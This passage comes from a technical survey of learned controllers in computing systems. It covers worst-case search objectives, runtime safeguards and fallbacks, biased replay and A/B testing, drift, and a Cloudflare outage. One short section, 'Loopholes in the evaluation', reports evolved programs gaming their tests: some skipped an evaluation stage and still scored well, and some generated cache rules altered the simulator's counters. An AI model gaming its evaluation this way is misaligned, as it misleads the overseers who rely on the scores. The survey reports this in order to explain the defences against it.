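The researchers' alternative, TAILOR, compares the new rule with the baseline on each stream and minimises the average loss over the worst 5% of streams. Suppose that, among the worst five of 100 streams, a rule loses 30% on one and gains 1% on each of the other four. The 95th percentile is a gain of 1%, but the average of the five is a loss of 5.2%. TAILOR would therefore penalise this rule, whereas a search that targets the 95th percentile would not.

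The table shows results on five later days of requests, averaged over five searches for each target.

| Target of the search | Average gain over baseline | Streams that got worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Same, with harder test cases added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
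| Average of the worst 5% (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| No search: a rule designed by people | 6.2% | none | 2.4% better |

Adding harder test cases didn't remove the regressions, because the search could still offset them with larger gains elsewhere. TAILOR almost eliminated them but cut the average gain by more than half. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who bears the losses. An operator that owns all the jobs might prefer the higher average, but a cloud customer whose requests come in short streams would not.

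The TAILOR results come from replaying recorded requests, so TAILOR is at the simulation stage. Hand-written rules can have similar hidden failures. Karimi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a rule used in production in Microsoft's wide-area network. It found a traffic pattern for which the rule served 40% less demand than the best possible solution.

### Loopholes in the evaluation

A program can also earn a high score without doing its task. When Cheng and colleagues evolved code to detect failures in a group of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored well. In the *Vulcan* study, four of ten generated cache rules changed the simulator's internal counters, which they were only supposed to read.

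*Vulcan* fixed this by giving the generated code a narrow interface with no direct access to the simulator. The Borg function is similarly narrow, since it receives four numbers and returns one. But a narrow interface can't correct an inaccurate simulator. If a simulator modelled every job as using all the memory it requested, for example, the search would favour rules that suit such jobs. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) likewise note in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that a candidate that scores well in a simulator may cost more or break requirements once deployed. Google's measurements after the rollout are therefore more important evidence than the simulator's score.

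### After release, the code stays the same

The Borg scoring function stays the same when the workload changes. Google regularly retrains its lifetime model, but has not reported whether it has rerun the search for the scoring function. The 2026 post gives no newer figure for how much capacity the function recovers. The function may remain effective for a long time because it uses only shares of free capacity, which still make sense if Google buys bigger machines. PolicySmith's cache rule is more likely to need changing because it contains fixed numbers of bytes and units of time.

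A neural network doesn't adapt after release either unless someone retrains it, and Fugu's frozen copy shows that leaving a network unchanged can be harmless. Dwivedula and colleagues propose running a new search whenever monitoring detects that the workload has changed. The old rule would stay in use, with worse performance, until the new one was ready. *Autopoiesis* (2026) proposes a system for serving language models that keeps rewriting its own rules as conditions change. Replacing rules more often leaves engineers less time to read each one before it goes live.

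## How can an operator tell when to fall back?

An operator can watch the controller's inputs, the model's confidence, the action it proposes and the outcome. Checks before an action takes effect can prevent harm but miss many faults. Outcomes reveal more kinds of fault, but only after some harm has occurred. SOL, a framework from Microsoft and two universities, combines several of these checks. On a test server, a broken model increased power use by 268% without these checks and by 18% with them. When harmful decisions are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, so the value of a fallback depends heavily on how good the baseline that takes over is.

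### Inputs, confidence, actions and outcomes

SOL's core-lending agent, mentioned in the first section, reads processor use every 50 microseconds and predicts how many cores customers' virtual machines will need over the next 25 milliseconds.

A range check can reject an impossible reading, such as 60 busy cores on a server that has 52, before the model uses it. But it would accept a reading of 20 when the true number is 30. Operators can also compare recent inputs with the training data to detect distribution shift. This takes several readings, because one unusual value is weak evidence of a shift, and it can flag unfamiliar conditions that the model would have handled well. *Mowgli* describes a design for video calls in which a shift in the logged data triggers retraining, not a fallback.

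An operator can check a model's confidence as soon as it makes a prediction. But if engineers estimate confidence from how much several networks disagree, as BCOOLER's designers did, they miss any error that all the networks share.

A check on the proposed action also works before any harm occurs. It can stop the agent from lending 60 cores, but it doesn't show whether lending ten is wise at that moment. *Canopy* (2024) applies a more demanding check to controllers that decide how much data a sender may have in transit. One of its conditions is that a 5% error in the measured delay should change that amount by no more than 1%. To check this, the software calculates bounds on the neural network's output for the whole range of possible errors.

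Orca, an existing learned controller, provably met that condition on fewer than 5% of steps, so an operator who fell back after every failed proof would hardly ever use it. Including the condition in the training reward raised the share of steps that provably met it to between 44% and 70%. A failed proof doesn't mean that the controller would misbehave, because the calculated bounds are wider than the real ones.

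Simpler limits can still help. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026), a poor controller caused long delays for urgent traffic while bulk traffic did well. Reserving a minimum share of the link for urgent traffic prevented this, whatever the controller proposed. The method's wider safety guarantees depended on assumptions about the network and failed more often as those assumptions became too optimistic.

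Monitoring outcomes can reveal a fault whatever its cause. The core-lending agent's outcome check monitors waiting times, so it detects a mistake only after customers have waited. Other systems can take much longer to detect one; Azure's automatic indexing, for example, may need up to 72 hours to judge a new index. An outcome check also misses any harm that its measure doesn't cover.

### How SOL combines the checks

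Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of the management programs (agents) on Azure's servers could benefit from learning. These agents run at low priority under tight limits, such as 1% of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory. A busy server can therefore delay an agent when its decision matters most.

Developers who use SOL write a test that checks each new reading, and only readings that pass reach the model. They also write a test of the model's accuracy, which SOL runs at regular intervals. If the model fails, SOL uses default predictions instead. The model keeps learning in the meantime, so it can recover without anyone restarting it.

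In SOL, every prediction has an expiry time, including default predictions. If no valid prediction arrives within a set time, the actuator, a separate loop that carries out actions, takes a safe action.

The actuator has an outcome check that doesn't depend on the model. If the check fails, SOL runs a corrective step the developers wrote in advance and pauses the actuator until the problem has passed. Wang and colleagues call this the last line of defence, because the earlier checks may catch a fault before customers notice it.

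Finally, each agent needs a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server to a normal state. Engineers on call can safely run this function at any time, and more than once, without knowing how the agent works. They can do so even if the agent has crashed or stopped responding.

### Three agents and their safeguards

The overclocking agent chooses a processor speed of 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz for each virtual machine every second. It rejects impossible readings of how many instructions the processor completes. It also compares the reward from running faster with the reward expected at normal speed, averaged over the last ten decisions, and defaults to normal speed if running faster doesn't bring a higher reward. The actuator, which sets the speed, also returns to normal speed if it has no valid prediction after five seconds.

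The agent's outcome check estimates how much of the processor's time goes to useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

Suppose that out of 1,000 cycles, a core is active for 600 but spends 500 of those waiting for data. Then α is 0.1, and overclocking would help little because the core would still spend most of its active time waiting. The agent stops overclocking when the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds falls below a threshold.

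The core-lending agent discards readings from periods when customers use all their cores, because those readings don't show how many more they would have used. Autopilot has the same problem with tasks killed for exceeding their memory limits. The agent's model check measures how often its predictions leave customers without a spare core. The agent returns every core if no prediction arrives within 100 milliseconds or if customers' processors wait too long.

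The memory agent decides which data to move from fast memory to cheaper, slower memory. To find out what customers are using, it scans each region of memory at intervals of 0.3 to 9.6 seconds. Frequent scans slow the customer's work, so the agent learns how rarely it can scan each region. To check its model, it scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate and treats the results as correct. If the model's chosen rates miss more than 25% of the accesses, the model fails the check, and the agent moves only the least-used 5% of regions to slow memory. If more than 20% of all accesses still go to slow memory, the actuator moves the 100 busiest regions back.

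### What the safeguards prevented

Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced faults and measured their effects with and without the relevant safeguards. For the core-lending agent, the table shows the effect on customers' 99th-percentile response times.

| Agent | Fault or difficult condition | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking | 5% of readings are impossible | 17% lower performance | No loss |
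| Overclocking | Model always picks the top speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Overclocking | Predictions stop for 30 seconds | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Core lending | Model learns from misleading readings | Up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Core lending | Predictions stop for one second | Up to 30% slower | Slowdown up to three times smaller |
| Memory | Workload keeps starting and stopping | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

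The memory test shows why an outcome check alone isn't enough. The workload ran for 150 seconds, slept for 80 and then repeated. With only the outcome check, the agent recovered immediately from two brief problems, but it took minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds in a row. With the model check also on, the agent stopped using the model's predictions when they were inaccurate and avoided the problem.

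The 268% increase came from a program that spent most of its time waiting for a disk. The same broken model did no harm to a busy storage program, because that program benefited from the top speed. An operator watching only the storage program's results wouldn't have known the model was broken until the workload changed.

The safeguards took little extra code. The core-lending agent had about 1,900 lines originally and 1,990 in SOL. However, all the tests ran on a single test server, so SOL and its three agents belong to the simulation stage. The researchers also chose faults that their safeguards were designed to catch, so the results are good evidence that the safeguards work as intended but little evidence of how they would handle unanticipated faults.

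### Which signal should switch Pensieve off?

SOL's developers choose their own checks, so they still need to know which signals are reliable. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three signals for deciding when to switch from Pensieve to a simple buffer rule.

One signal was unfamiliar input. At each step, the system calculated the average and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds. A small model then checked whether the recent sequence of these figures resembled the training data. The system fell back when the model classified three sequences in a row as unfamiliar.

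The other two signals measured the model's confidence. The first was how much the preferred bitrates differed among five copies of Pensieve that the team trained from different random starting points. The second was how much five networks differed in their predictions of a single copy's future reward. In both cases, the system ignored the two most extreme outputs and switched only if the disagreement fluctuated strongly for long enough.

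A detector can look safe because it switches to the fallback all the time. To compare the three versions fairly, the team set the thresholds so that all three scored the same when the test network resembled the training network. They used recordings of mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial datasets.

When training and test data matched, Pensieve beat the buffer rule on all six data sets. The versions with a fallback scored between Pensieve and the buffer rule, because they sometimes fell back when they didn't need to. On the 30 mismatched combinations, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random.

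All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on the mismatched data. The input check had the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement about future rewards gave the highest single score. Disagreement about bitrates was the least reliable signal, and its average was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained copies learn different but equally good policies. The copies would then disagree even on familiar networks, so the threshold would have to be too loose to catch real problems.

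This suggests that disagreement among networks is more useful when they predict a quantity with one right answer, such as BCOOLER's temperatures, than when they choose among several good options. The input check was also the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve.

The evidence comes from emulated networks, and some of the mismatches were extreme. On Puffer, where a frozen copy of Fugu kept working well for months, a sensitive input check might have caused many unnecessary fallbacks.

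### Guardrails in the operating system

An operating system makes many decisions too quickly for anyone to review them, whereas a chatbot's user can read its answers and notice a mistake. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an overview of a university project to build an operating system around learned policies, warns that wrong decisions there can be catastrophic and hard to detect.

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose guardrails that developers write as short rules. Each rule states a condition that should hold, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The conditions can cover inputs, outputs or the behaviour of the whole system, such as whether any program has waited too long for the processor. If a condition fails, the system can log the problem, return to the old policy, retrain the model, or slow or stop other programs to free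 resources.

Their example uses LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a flash drive will answer a request quickly. If the model predicts a delay, the system sends the request to another drive with the same data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model has sent requests to a slow drive by mistake. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail switches the model off. In the team's test, average delay fell afterward. The example rule has no condition for switching the model back on.

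Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each safeguard to one agent, which makes it hard to protect goals that several agents affect, such as fairness between programs. But system-wide guardrails can interfere with each other. One guardrail might stop a program to free memory and trigger another that protects the program, so the system could switch back and forth between them. A malicious program could also force constant retraining by feeding the model strange inputs. The work is a proposal with a small demonstration in simulation.

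Dubeyko (2026), in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, proposes four modes instead of an on/off switch for the model. In emergency mode, the kernel, the core of the operating system, does not use the model. In learning mode, it uses the model's recommendations for some operations, and in collaboration mode for half of them. It enters the fourth mode, where it relies on the model, only once the recommendations have proved better than the hand-written algorithm, and it returns to learning mode if they get worse. This would let the operator keep comparing the model with the hand-written algorithm, though half the operations is a large share to risk on an unproven model. Dubeyko has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements.

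### Correcting one decision

A guardrail can also change a single decision and leave the learned controller in charge. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, describe ReGuard, which looks for conditions where a learned controller does much worse than a simple one:

regret = score of the best simple controller − score of the learned controller

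Regret is the gap between the two controllers' scores. It stays small when the connection is broken, because both controllers score low. High regret means that a better decision was available. For example, on a fast link that occasionally lost packets, a learned controller called Sage delivered 94% less data than BBR, a standard hand-written algorithm.

ReGuard compares the two controllers' decisions in such cases and turns the differences into readable rules. Each rule detects a risky state and makes the controller slightly more cautious or bolder. In a test of a controller that assigns jobs to servers, the rules corrected its tendency to send small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle.

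The rules removed 79–85% of the worst performance gaps in the first round, across Pensieve, Sage and the job controller. They also slightly improved results under normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases often made those results worse. These results come from simulators and emulated networks. The rules can detect only states that resemble failures the search has already found, though they also helped on difficult cases found by other search methods.

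### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a controller makes a million decisions a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 900, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. An alarm would come roughly every eight seconds, too often for people to review them all, so the response has to be automatic.

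Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each harmful decision delays a customer by 1 second compared with the baseline, and the baseline is slower by a fixed amount on every other decision. The detector saves 900 seconds a day by catching harmful decisions. If the fixed amount is 1 millisecond, false alarms add only 10 seconds a day, so falling back is clearly worthwhile.

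But in that case the learned controller is barely worth having. Without the detector, it gains 999 seconds a day on ordinary decisions and loses 1,000 on harmful ones. With the detector, it gains a net 889 seconds a day, or less than a millisecond per decision. That may not justify maintaining both a model and a detector. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) argues that a mediocre but robust rule often beats a learned policy in production, partly because the learned policy always needs drift detection, retraining and retesting. Pensieve's results on Puffer fit this argument, since it had no clear advantage over the buffer rule even without counting that work.

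### When the baseline is much worse or out of date

If the baseline is 0.2 seconds slower on ordinary decisions, the false alarms add 1,998 seconds of delay a day. That is more than twice what the detector saves, so the operator would do better without it. The same detector is worth using if a harmful decision is worse than a delay of about 2.2 seconds. Preventing an overheated server or a failed service could easily justify far more false alarms.

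An operator can also reduce unnecessary fallbacks by waiting for several alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did. If the alarms were independent, three consecutive false ones would occur about once in a million tries. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, because one unusual condition affects several readings. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to a real fault and misses a single harmful decision. Small corrections like ReGuard's can also make each false alarm less disruptive.

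Average results from a quiet period can be a poor reason to remove a guardrail. *HELIOS* (2026) tested a controller that places services on cloud machines, including cheap ones that the provider can take back. Under normal conditions, removing the guardrails cut the bill by 70% with no detectable loss of reliability. But when the researchers made the provider reclaim machines ten times as often, the most important services were down 97–98% of the time without the guardrails. With them, those services missed their targets only about 0.2% of the time, although the bill doubled.

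A baseline that nobody maintains may fail when the operator needs it. Engineers may have tuned it for older hardware, or the company may have used up the spare capacity it depends on. At Google, for example, Autopilot's tighter limits freed a lot of memory. If Google has since filled that memory with other work, it couldn't return every job to its old limit at once.

Keeping a small share of live traffic on the baseline would reveal such problems early and show whether the learned controller is still better, but it means deliberately giving some users worse service. SOL's agents mostly avoid the problem by returning to a safe state, such as normal processor speed, which needs much less upkeep than an old controller. This works only where a safe state exists. A video player, for example, always has to choose some bitrate.

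### Documented triggers and fallbacks

Automatic fallbacks on live systems mostly respond to outcomes, while checks for unfamiliar inputs come mainly from research. Operators rarely publish how often their fallbacks trigger. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* recommends reporting that figure alongside performance and violations, and warns that monitoring a system and keeping a baseline ready doesn't provide a mathematical guarantee. The table omits Microsoft's Teams controller and Meta's cooling controller because their published accounts describe no automatic fallback.

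| System | Trigger | Response | Deployment stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's datacenter cooling | Violation of a safety constraint | Neutral state, then the site's own rules | Apparently on by default at some sites |
| BCOOLER | No permitted action, or a sensor limit exceeded by a set tolerance | Rulebook, until a person restarts BCOOLER | Trial on live equipment |
| OnRL | Rising delay above an adaptive threshold | Google Congestion Control, until the rise ends | Trial on live traffic |
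| Azure automatic indexing | Slower queries or no significant improvement | Removal of the new index | In production, off by default |
| QO-Advisor | Predicted saving below 10% in testing | Default query plan stays in use | On by default for some workloads |
| Auto-WLM | Query runs too long in the short queue | Restart as a long query | Probably on by default |
| SOL overclocking agent | Poor recent rewards, no prediction for 5 seconds, or little useful work | Normal processor speed | Simulation |
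| SOL core-lending agent | Long processor waits, or no prediction for 100 milliseconds | Return of all borrowed cores | Simulation |
| SOL memory agent | More than 20% of accesses go to slow memory | Busiest 100 regions return to fast memory | Simulation |
| Pensieve with an input check | Three unfamiliar results in a row | Buffer rule | Simulation |
| LinnOS with a guardrail | More than 5% of requests wrongly sent to a slow drive | Model switched off | Simulation |
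| ReGuard | Current state matches a known risk | Small correction to the action | Simulation |

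## Why did tests before release miss failures?

Replaying recorded data can mislead because the old controller's choices affected what was recorded. A/B tests can mislead because both groups share a network, so one group's traffic affects the other's. At Netflix, two A/B tests found that a cap on video bitrates lowered download speeds by about 5%, but applying the cap to nearly all traffic raised them by 12%. Tests also contain few rare cases and can't include workload changes that happen after release, so operators need fallbacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a learned model's input file triggered a major outage, although the model's predictions were not at fault.

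### Recorded speeds depend on the old controller

Engineers usually test a new bitrate algorithm offline by replaying download speeds that they recorded while another algorithm was running. This assumes that the new algorithm would have had the same speeds. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that the assumption fails on Puffer's data. A connection needs time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that picks small chunks gets lower speeds than one that picks large chunks on the same link.

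The analysis covered more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections from July 2020 to June 2021. Puffer assigns viewers at random, so the groups given BBA and BOLA2, two buffer rules, should have had equally good connections. Yet the recorded speeds differed clearly between the two groups.

The researchers then hid BBA's sessions and tried to predict its viewers' buffer levels from BOLA2's recordings. A standard replay predicted levels closer to BOLA2's than to BBA's. A learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict download times from the recordings, had the same bias.

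### How CausalSim corrects a recording

CausalSim splits each recorded speed into the condition of the network, which the algorithm can't change, and the effect of the algorithm's choice. In the simplest case:

speed = a × u

The measured speed is a times u, where u is the network's condition at that moment and a depends only on the size of the chunk. Nobody can observe u, but its average should be the same under every algorithm because the algorithms are assigned at random. Suppose one algorithm always picks small chunks and records 3 megabits per second on average, while another always picks large chunks and records 4. Then a must be 4/3 as large for large chunks as for small ones, so a download that ran at 1.5 megabits per second with a small chunk would have run at 2 with a large one.

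Real algorithms vary their choices, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the connection's condition from the recorded speed and the chosen chunk. The second predicts from that estimate which algorithm made the choice, and training adjusts the first to make this prediction fail, a method similar to the one Alibaba used with LOAM's query plans. The third predicts what would have happened after a different choice.

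CausalSim predicted the stall rates of algorithms it had not trained on with errors of 2% to 28%. The replay simulator's errors were 49–68%, and the ordinary neural network's were 29–187%.

A live test gave stronger evidence. BOLA1, a close relative of BOLA2, had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and the researchers suspected that its two constants were badly chosen. They used CausalSim to try more than 150 variants of BOLA1 and BBA in two days, and put one of them on the live site. The replay simulator predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA. It actually stalled 30% less, with similar picture quality. (This is the tuned rule that the learned controller Maguro later beat.)

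The test covered one version of one hand-written rule, so it is weak evidence of how often replay gets the direction wrong. CausalSim also needs data from a randomised trial, and it works only if the controller can't change the underlying conditions, which rules out controllers that reroute traffic.

A biased simulator does more damage when a learned controller also trains in it, because the policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

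Simple replay can't test some decisions, such as which server should run a job when servers have different speeds, because the job's recorded running time applies only to the server that ran it. In a synthetic test with eight such servers, CausalSim's median error in predicting processing times was 24%, compared with 124% for ordinary supervised learning.

### Users also shape the logs

Database logs have a related bias, because people rewrite or abandon queries that run too slowly. Marcus, Tao and colleagues compared eight database vendors in *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*. The typical share of queries that repeated within a week ranged from 58% to 75% and tended to be higher on systems that took longer to start a new query.

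In another case, a vendor sped up queries that calculate totals by year, month and day at once. About 2% of customers had used these queries before, and about 6% did within 16 weeks. Some customers may have started using them because they read about the feature in the release notes. Still, the old logs would have been a poor guide to what customers would run on the new system.

The researchers warn that a learned optimizer could reinforce this pattern. If it trains mostly on repeated queries, it may experiment more in ways that hurt new ones, and users may then run fewer of them. The researchers haven't shown that this happens in practice. They also chose the eight vendors based on data availability.

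### When test groups share a link

An A/B test measures real outcomes, so it avoids the problems of replay. But it assumes that treating one group doesn't affect the other. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail badly on a busy link.

In a laboratory experiment, ten applications shared a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which divides its capacity roughly equally among connections. Each application gets 1 gigabit per second whether all ten open one connection or all ten open two. But if only one application opens two, there are 11 connections, so it gets 1.82 gigabits per second and each of the others gets 0.91. An A/B test would therefore suggest that a second connection doubles an application's speed. In the experiment, moving all ten applications to two connections tripled the share of data that had to be resent.

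A useful change can look harmful for the same reason. Connections that spaced out their packets were 50% slower than the others in every A/B test. When all the connections spaced out their packets, speeds were unchanged and far less data needed resending.

### Netflix's paired links

Netflix capped video bitrates early in the COVID-19 pandemic to relieve overloaded networks, and its traffic fell by 25% in many countries. Yet in a later A/B test, the cap seemed to make congestion slightly worse.

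To find out why, Spang and colleagues used two 100-gigabit-per-second links between Netflix and one internet provider, both regularly congested in peak hours. Over five days and about 14 million sessions, they capped 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second. This gave them an A/B test on each link. They could also estimate the effect of a nearly full rollout by comparing the capped sessions on the first link with the uncapped sessions on the second.

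| Measure | A/B tests within each link | Comparison between links |
|---|---|---|
| Download speed | About 5% lower | 12% higher |
| Minimum round-trip time | 5% and 12% longer | 24% shorter |
| Wait before playback | No significant reduction | 10% shorter |
| Video bitrate | Close to the full effect | 33% lower |

With most sessions capped, the link became congested later in the day and recovered sooner. All sessions on it benefited, including the uncapped 5%, whose downloads were 16% faster than those of uncapped sessions on the other link. An A/B test within one link can't detect this benefit because both groups receive it.

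In the week before the experiment, 20% more sessions had stalled on one of the two links than on the other, so the results for stalls are less certain. The results for download speeds and round-trip times are more convincing because those had not differed significantly between the links.

The cap was a fixed rule, but a learned controller that changes how much data viewers download could cause the same interference. Spang and colleagues don't know how much this interference affected published A/B tests of bitrate algorithms. The bias is probably small when the bottleneck is a viewer's home connection, because the two groups then rarely compete for bandwidth. But Facebook's reported 0.4% drop in stalls is so small that even slight interference could matter.

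### Switching nearly everyone at once

One remedy is a switchback test, which randomly assigns whole periods, such as days, to the new or the old controller. During each period, nearly all traffic on the chosen network uses the same controller. BCOOLER's trials had a similar design, alternating controllers daily.

Spang and colleagues reconstructed a switchback test by alternating each day between data from their two links. The test's margins of error included every result from the full comparison between links. A before-and-after comparison was less accurate, particularly for download speed, because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

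Switchback tests need many days, since each period provides roughly one independent measurement. They also expose nearly everyone on the chosen network to a new, possibly harmful controller. Spang and colleagues therefore recommend them alongside small A/B tests, which can still catch serious faults early.

The same problem can arise when a scheduler divides a group of servers between two algorithms. Ling and colleagues ran Google's NILAS on whole pools partly to check that splitting pools had not distorted their results. The gains in whole pools fell within the range of those in split pools, which is some evidence against distortion, although the two tests used different pools.

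### Rare queries and new ones

An unbiased test can still leave out the cases that matter most. *Redbench* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the queries in records from Amazon Redshift used about 25% of the processor time. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have a more than one-in-three chance of including none of these.

Engineers can add rare cases to a test, but a model trained for the best average performance may still handle them badly, as *Defining AI-Native Systems* points out.

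Other cases arise only after the test has run. *NeurBench* (2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the contents of a database change, from workload drift, in which the queries or their arrival rate change.

In *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how much database workloads changed at ByteDance over 30 days, across more than 35,000 applications. They grouped queries into templates, which are queries with the values left blank. In an average week, about 18% of a workload's templates had not appeared the week before. Some of these may have been old queries that run only monthly, but a test based on the previous week's queries would have missed them too.

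The values in familiar templates also changed. One application mostly asked for the newest records, whose ID numbers rose every week, so last week's queries would have provided little training data on this week's numbers. The researchers retrain GRASP, their model for estimating row counts, every week. In tests on three databases, it outperformed earlier models that learn from past queries.

### How quickly does a model go out of date?

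Data drift can be much slower. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) kept a benchmark's queries fixed while its data grew. The best optimizer hint had changed for 1% of queries after a month, 10% after a year and 21% after two years. Hints like those QO-Advisor stores might therefore stay useful for a long time if the jobs themselves don't change, though a benchmark can't measure how often real jobs change.

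Sudden changes affect some models much more than others. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested forecasts of computing demand on records from Alibaba. After an artificial jump in the workload, a fixed model's error rose by less than 8% on one set of records and about fourfold on a more volatile one. (The paper calls the second increase fivefold, but the error it reports rose from 0.033 to 0.129.) Because the jumps were artificial, the results don't show how often a live system would face one.

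An operator could wait to retrain a model until a detector finds drift. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this on capacity forecasts at an industrial partner. The forecasts were usually about as accurate as with monthly retraining, and sometimes more accurate, but a fixed schedule worked best for some types of data. Google's model of virtual machine lifetimes was still accurate after a month, and Fugu's frozen copy stayed accurate for much longer. These results vary too much to support a general rule about when to retrain.

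### An outage that began with a model's input

A change elsewhere in the company can also break a learned system, even when the workload stays the same. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Its Bot Management system uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and customers can block requests based on the score. The model scored every request on the network by default.

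Every five minutes, a database query produced a new file listing the model's inputs. Cloudflare sent each file quickly to its whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query didn't specify which database to search, so it began to return duplicate inputs from a second one. The model normally used about 60 inputs. The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for at most 200, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit. Visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

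The fault was hard to diagnose because the permissions change was reaching the database gradually. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack. They restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the outage began.

An older version of the software also failed, but without returning errors. It gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would also have blocked many real people. Monitoring that counted only error pages would have missed this.

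The model's predictions did not cause the failure, and a hand-written filter that read the same file could have crashed too. But learned systems often depend on more supporting parts. *Defining AI-Native Systems* notes that replacing a 50-line rule with a model adds training systems, stores of input data and retraining triggers, each of which can fail. Google releases each version of its lifetime model gradually through Borg, which reduces the risk from a bad update. Cloudflare could not release its file gradually because the file had to spread quickly.

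The limit of 200 inputs worked as a guardrail, but the software responded badly when the limit was exceeded. Cloudflare has since changed its procedure so that the software keeps using the old file if it can't read a new one, and lets traffic through if there is no old file.

### Failures by cause

The table sorts failures from across the field by their main cause, though some could fit under more than one. It lists Maguro's poor results abroad under drift because the audience there differed from the one in Maguro's training data.

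| Cause | System | Failure | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator gap | Fugu trained in an emulator | Far worse than every other controller | Live randomised trial |
| Simulator gap | Video-call models tested by OnRL's designers | 51–65% more stalling than in the simulator | Laboratory testbed |
| Noise | Early rule changes in SCOPE | More than 40% of jobs regressed | Second run a week later |
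| Noise | OtterTune at a bank | Results with the same settings varied fourfold | Repeated runs over six months |
| Drift | Player settings studied for AZEEM | January's best choice often wasn't February's | Comparison between months |
| Drift | Maguro outside the United States | Much more stalling than Fugu | Live trial in 93 countries |
| Bad sensor or log | BCOOLER | Stuck sensors and mismatched units | Automatic checks and close monitoring |
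| Bad sensor or log | BCOOLER's early models | Predictions ignored the controller's actions | Tests with known answers |
| Bad sensor or log | Cloudflare's bot scoring | Oversized input file crashed the software | Outage |
| Wrong objective | Generated rules for accepting requests | Better average, but some streams got worse | Stream-by-stream replay of later days |
| Wrong objective | QO-Advisor | Less machine time, but about 20% of jobs ran slower | Pre-production reruns |
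| Interaction with another controller | OnRL and the video encoder | App didn't always send at the chosen rate | Gap between chosen and actual rates |
| Interaction with another controller | SQL Server's index tuner and query optimizer | New statistics led to a slower plan | Measured running times |

Engineers can find some of these faults before release with fairly simple checks. Repeating a test exposes noise, and questions with known answers can expose a model that has learned nothing useful from its log. A simulator gap is harder to find because the evidence has to come from outside the simulator. Even a good live trial's results can go out of date because of drift.

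The number of rows for each cause doesn't show how common that cause is. Interactions between controllers may be especially underreported, because a paper usually studies one controller and the fault may appear in another team's system.

### What operators leave out

Public outage reports are a poor way to count failures of learned controllers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Any of those categories could include failures involving a learned controller without mentioning it.

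News coverage of a cluster of outages in November 2026 is also vague about causes. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, gives only a broad explanation. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages were probably unconnected.

Most technology companies don't publish reviews of most of their outages, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)*. The small number of reports of learned controllers causing outages is therefore only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

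Companies also choose which experiments to publish, which can exaggerate gains even if every published number is correct. Suppose many operators test a controller that truly improves performance by 1%, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If they publish only statistically significant gains, they will publish about one trial in six, and the average published gain will be about 2.5%.

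Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for learned controllers, but the incentives suggest it exists. Marcus and colleagues note that most database vendors benefit financially from making their products' performance look good. Ling and colleagues report relative improvements for Google's scheduler and leave out commercially sensitive data, so outsiders can't check the absolute figures.

The largest gap in the published record is probably systems that operators withdrew. A team that removes a controller has little reason to spend months writing a paper about it, and its employer may not want one. Outsiders can't tell whether even QO-Advisor, which Microsoft described in detail, is still in use.

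The published papers contain many bad results about systems that worked overall. Alibaba reported that OnRL made steady connections worse and that LOAM saved almost nothing on two of its five test projects. These admissions are more believable than the headline gains because a company has little reason to invent them. Microsoft chose the main measure for its Teams trial in advance, but announcing the trial itself in advance would have been a stronger safeguard, because outsiders could then have asked about the result if no paper appeared.
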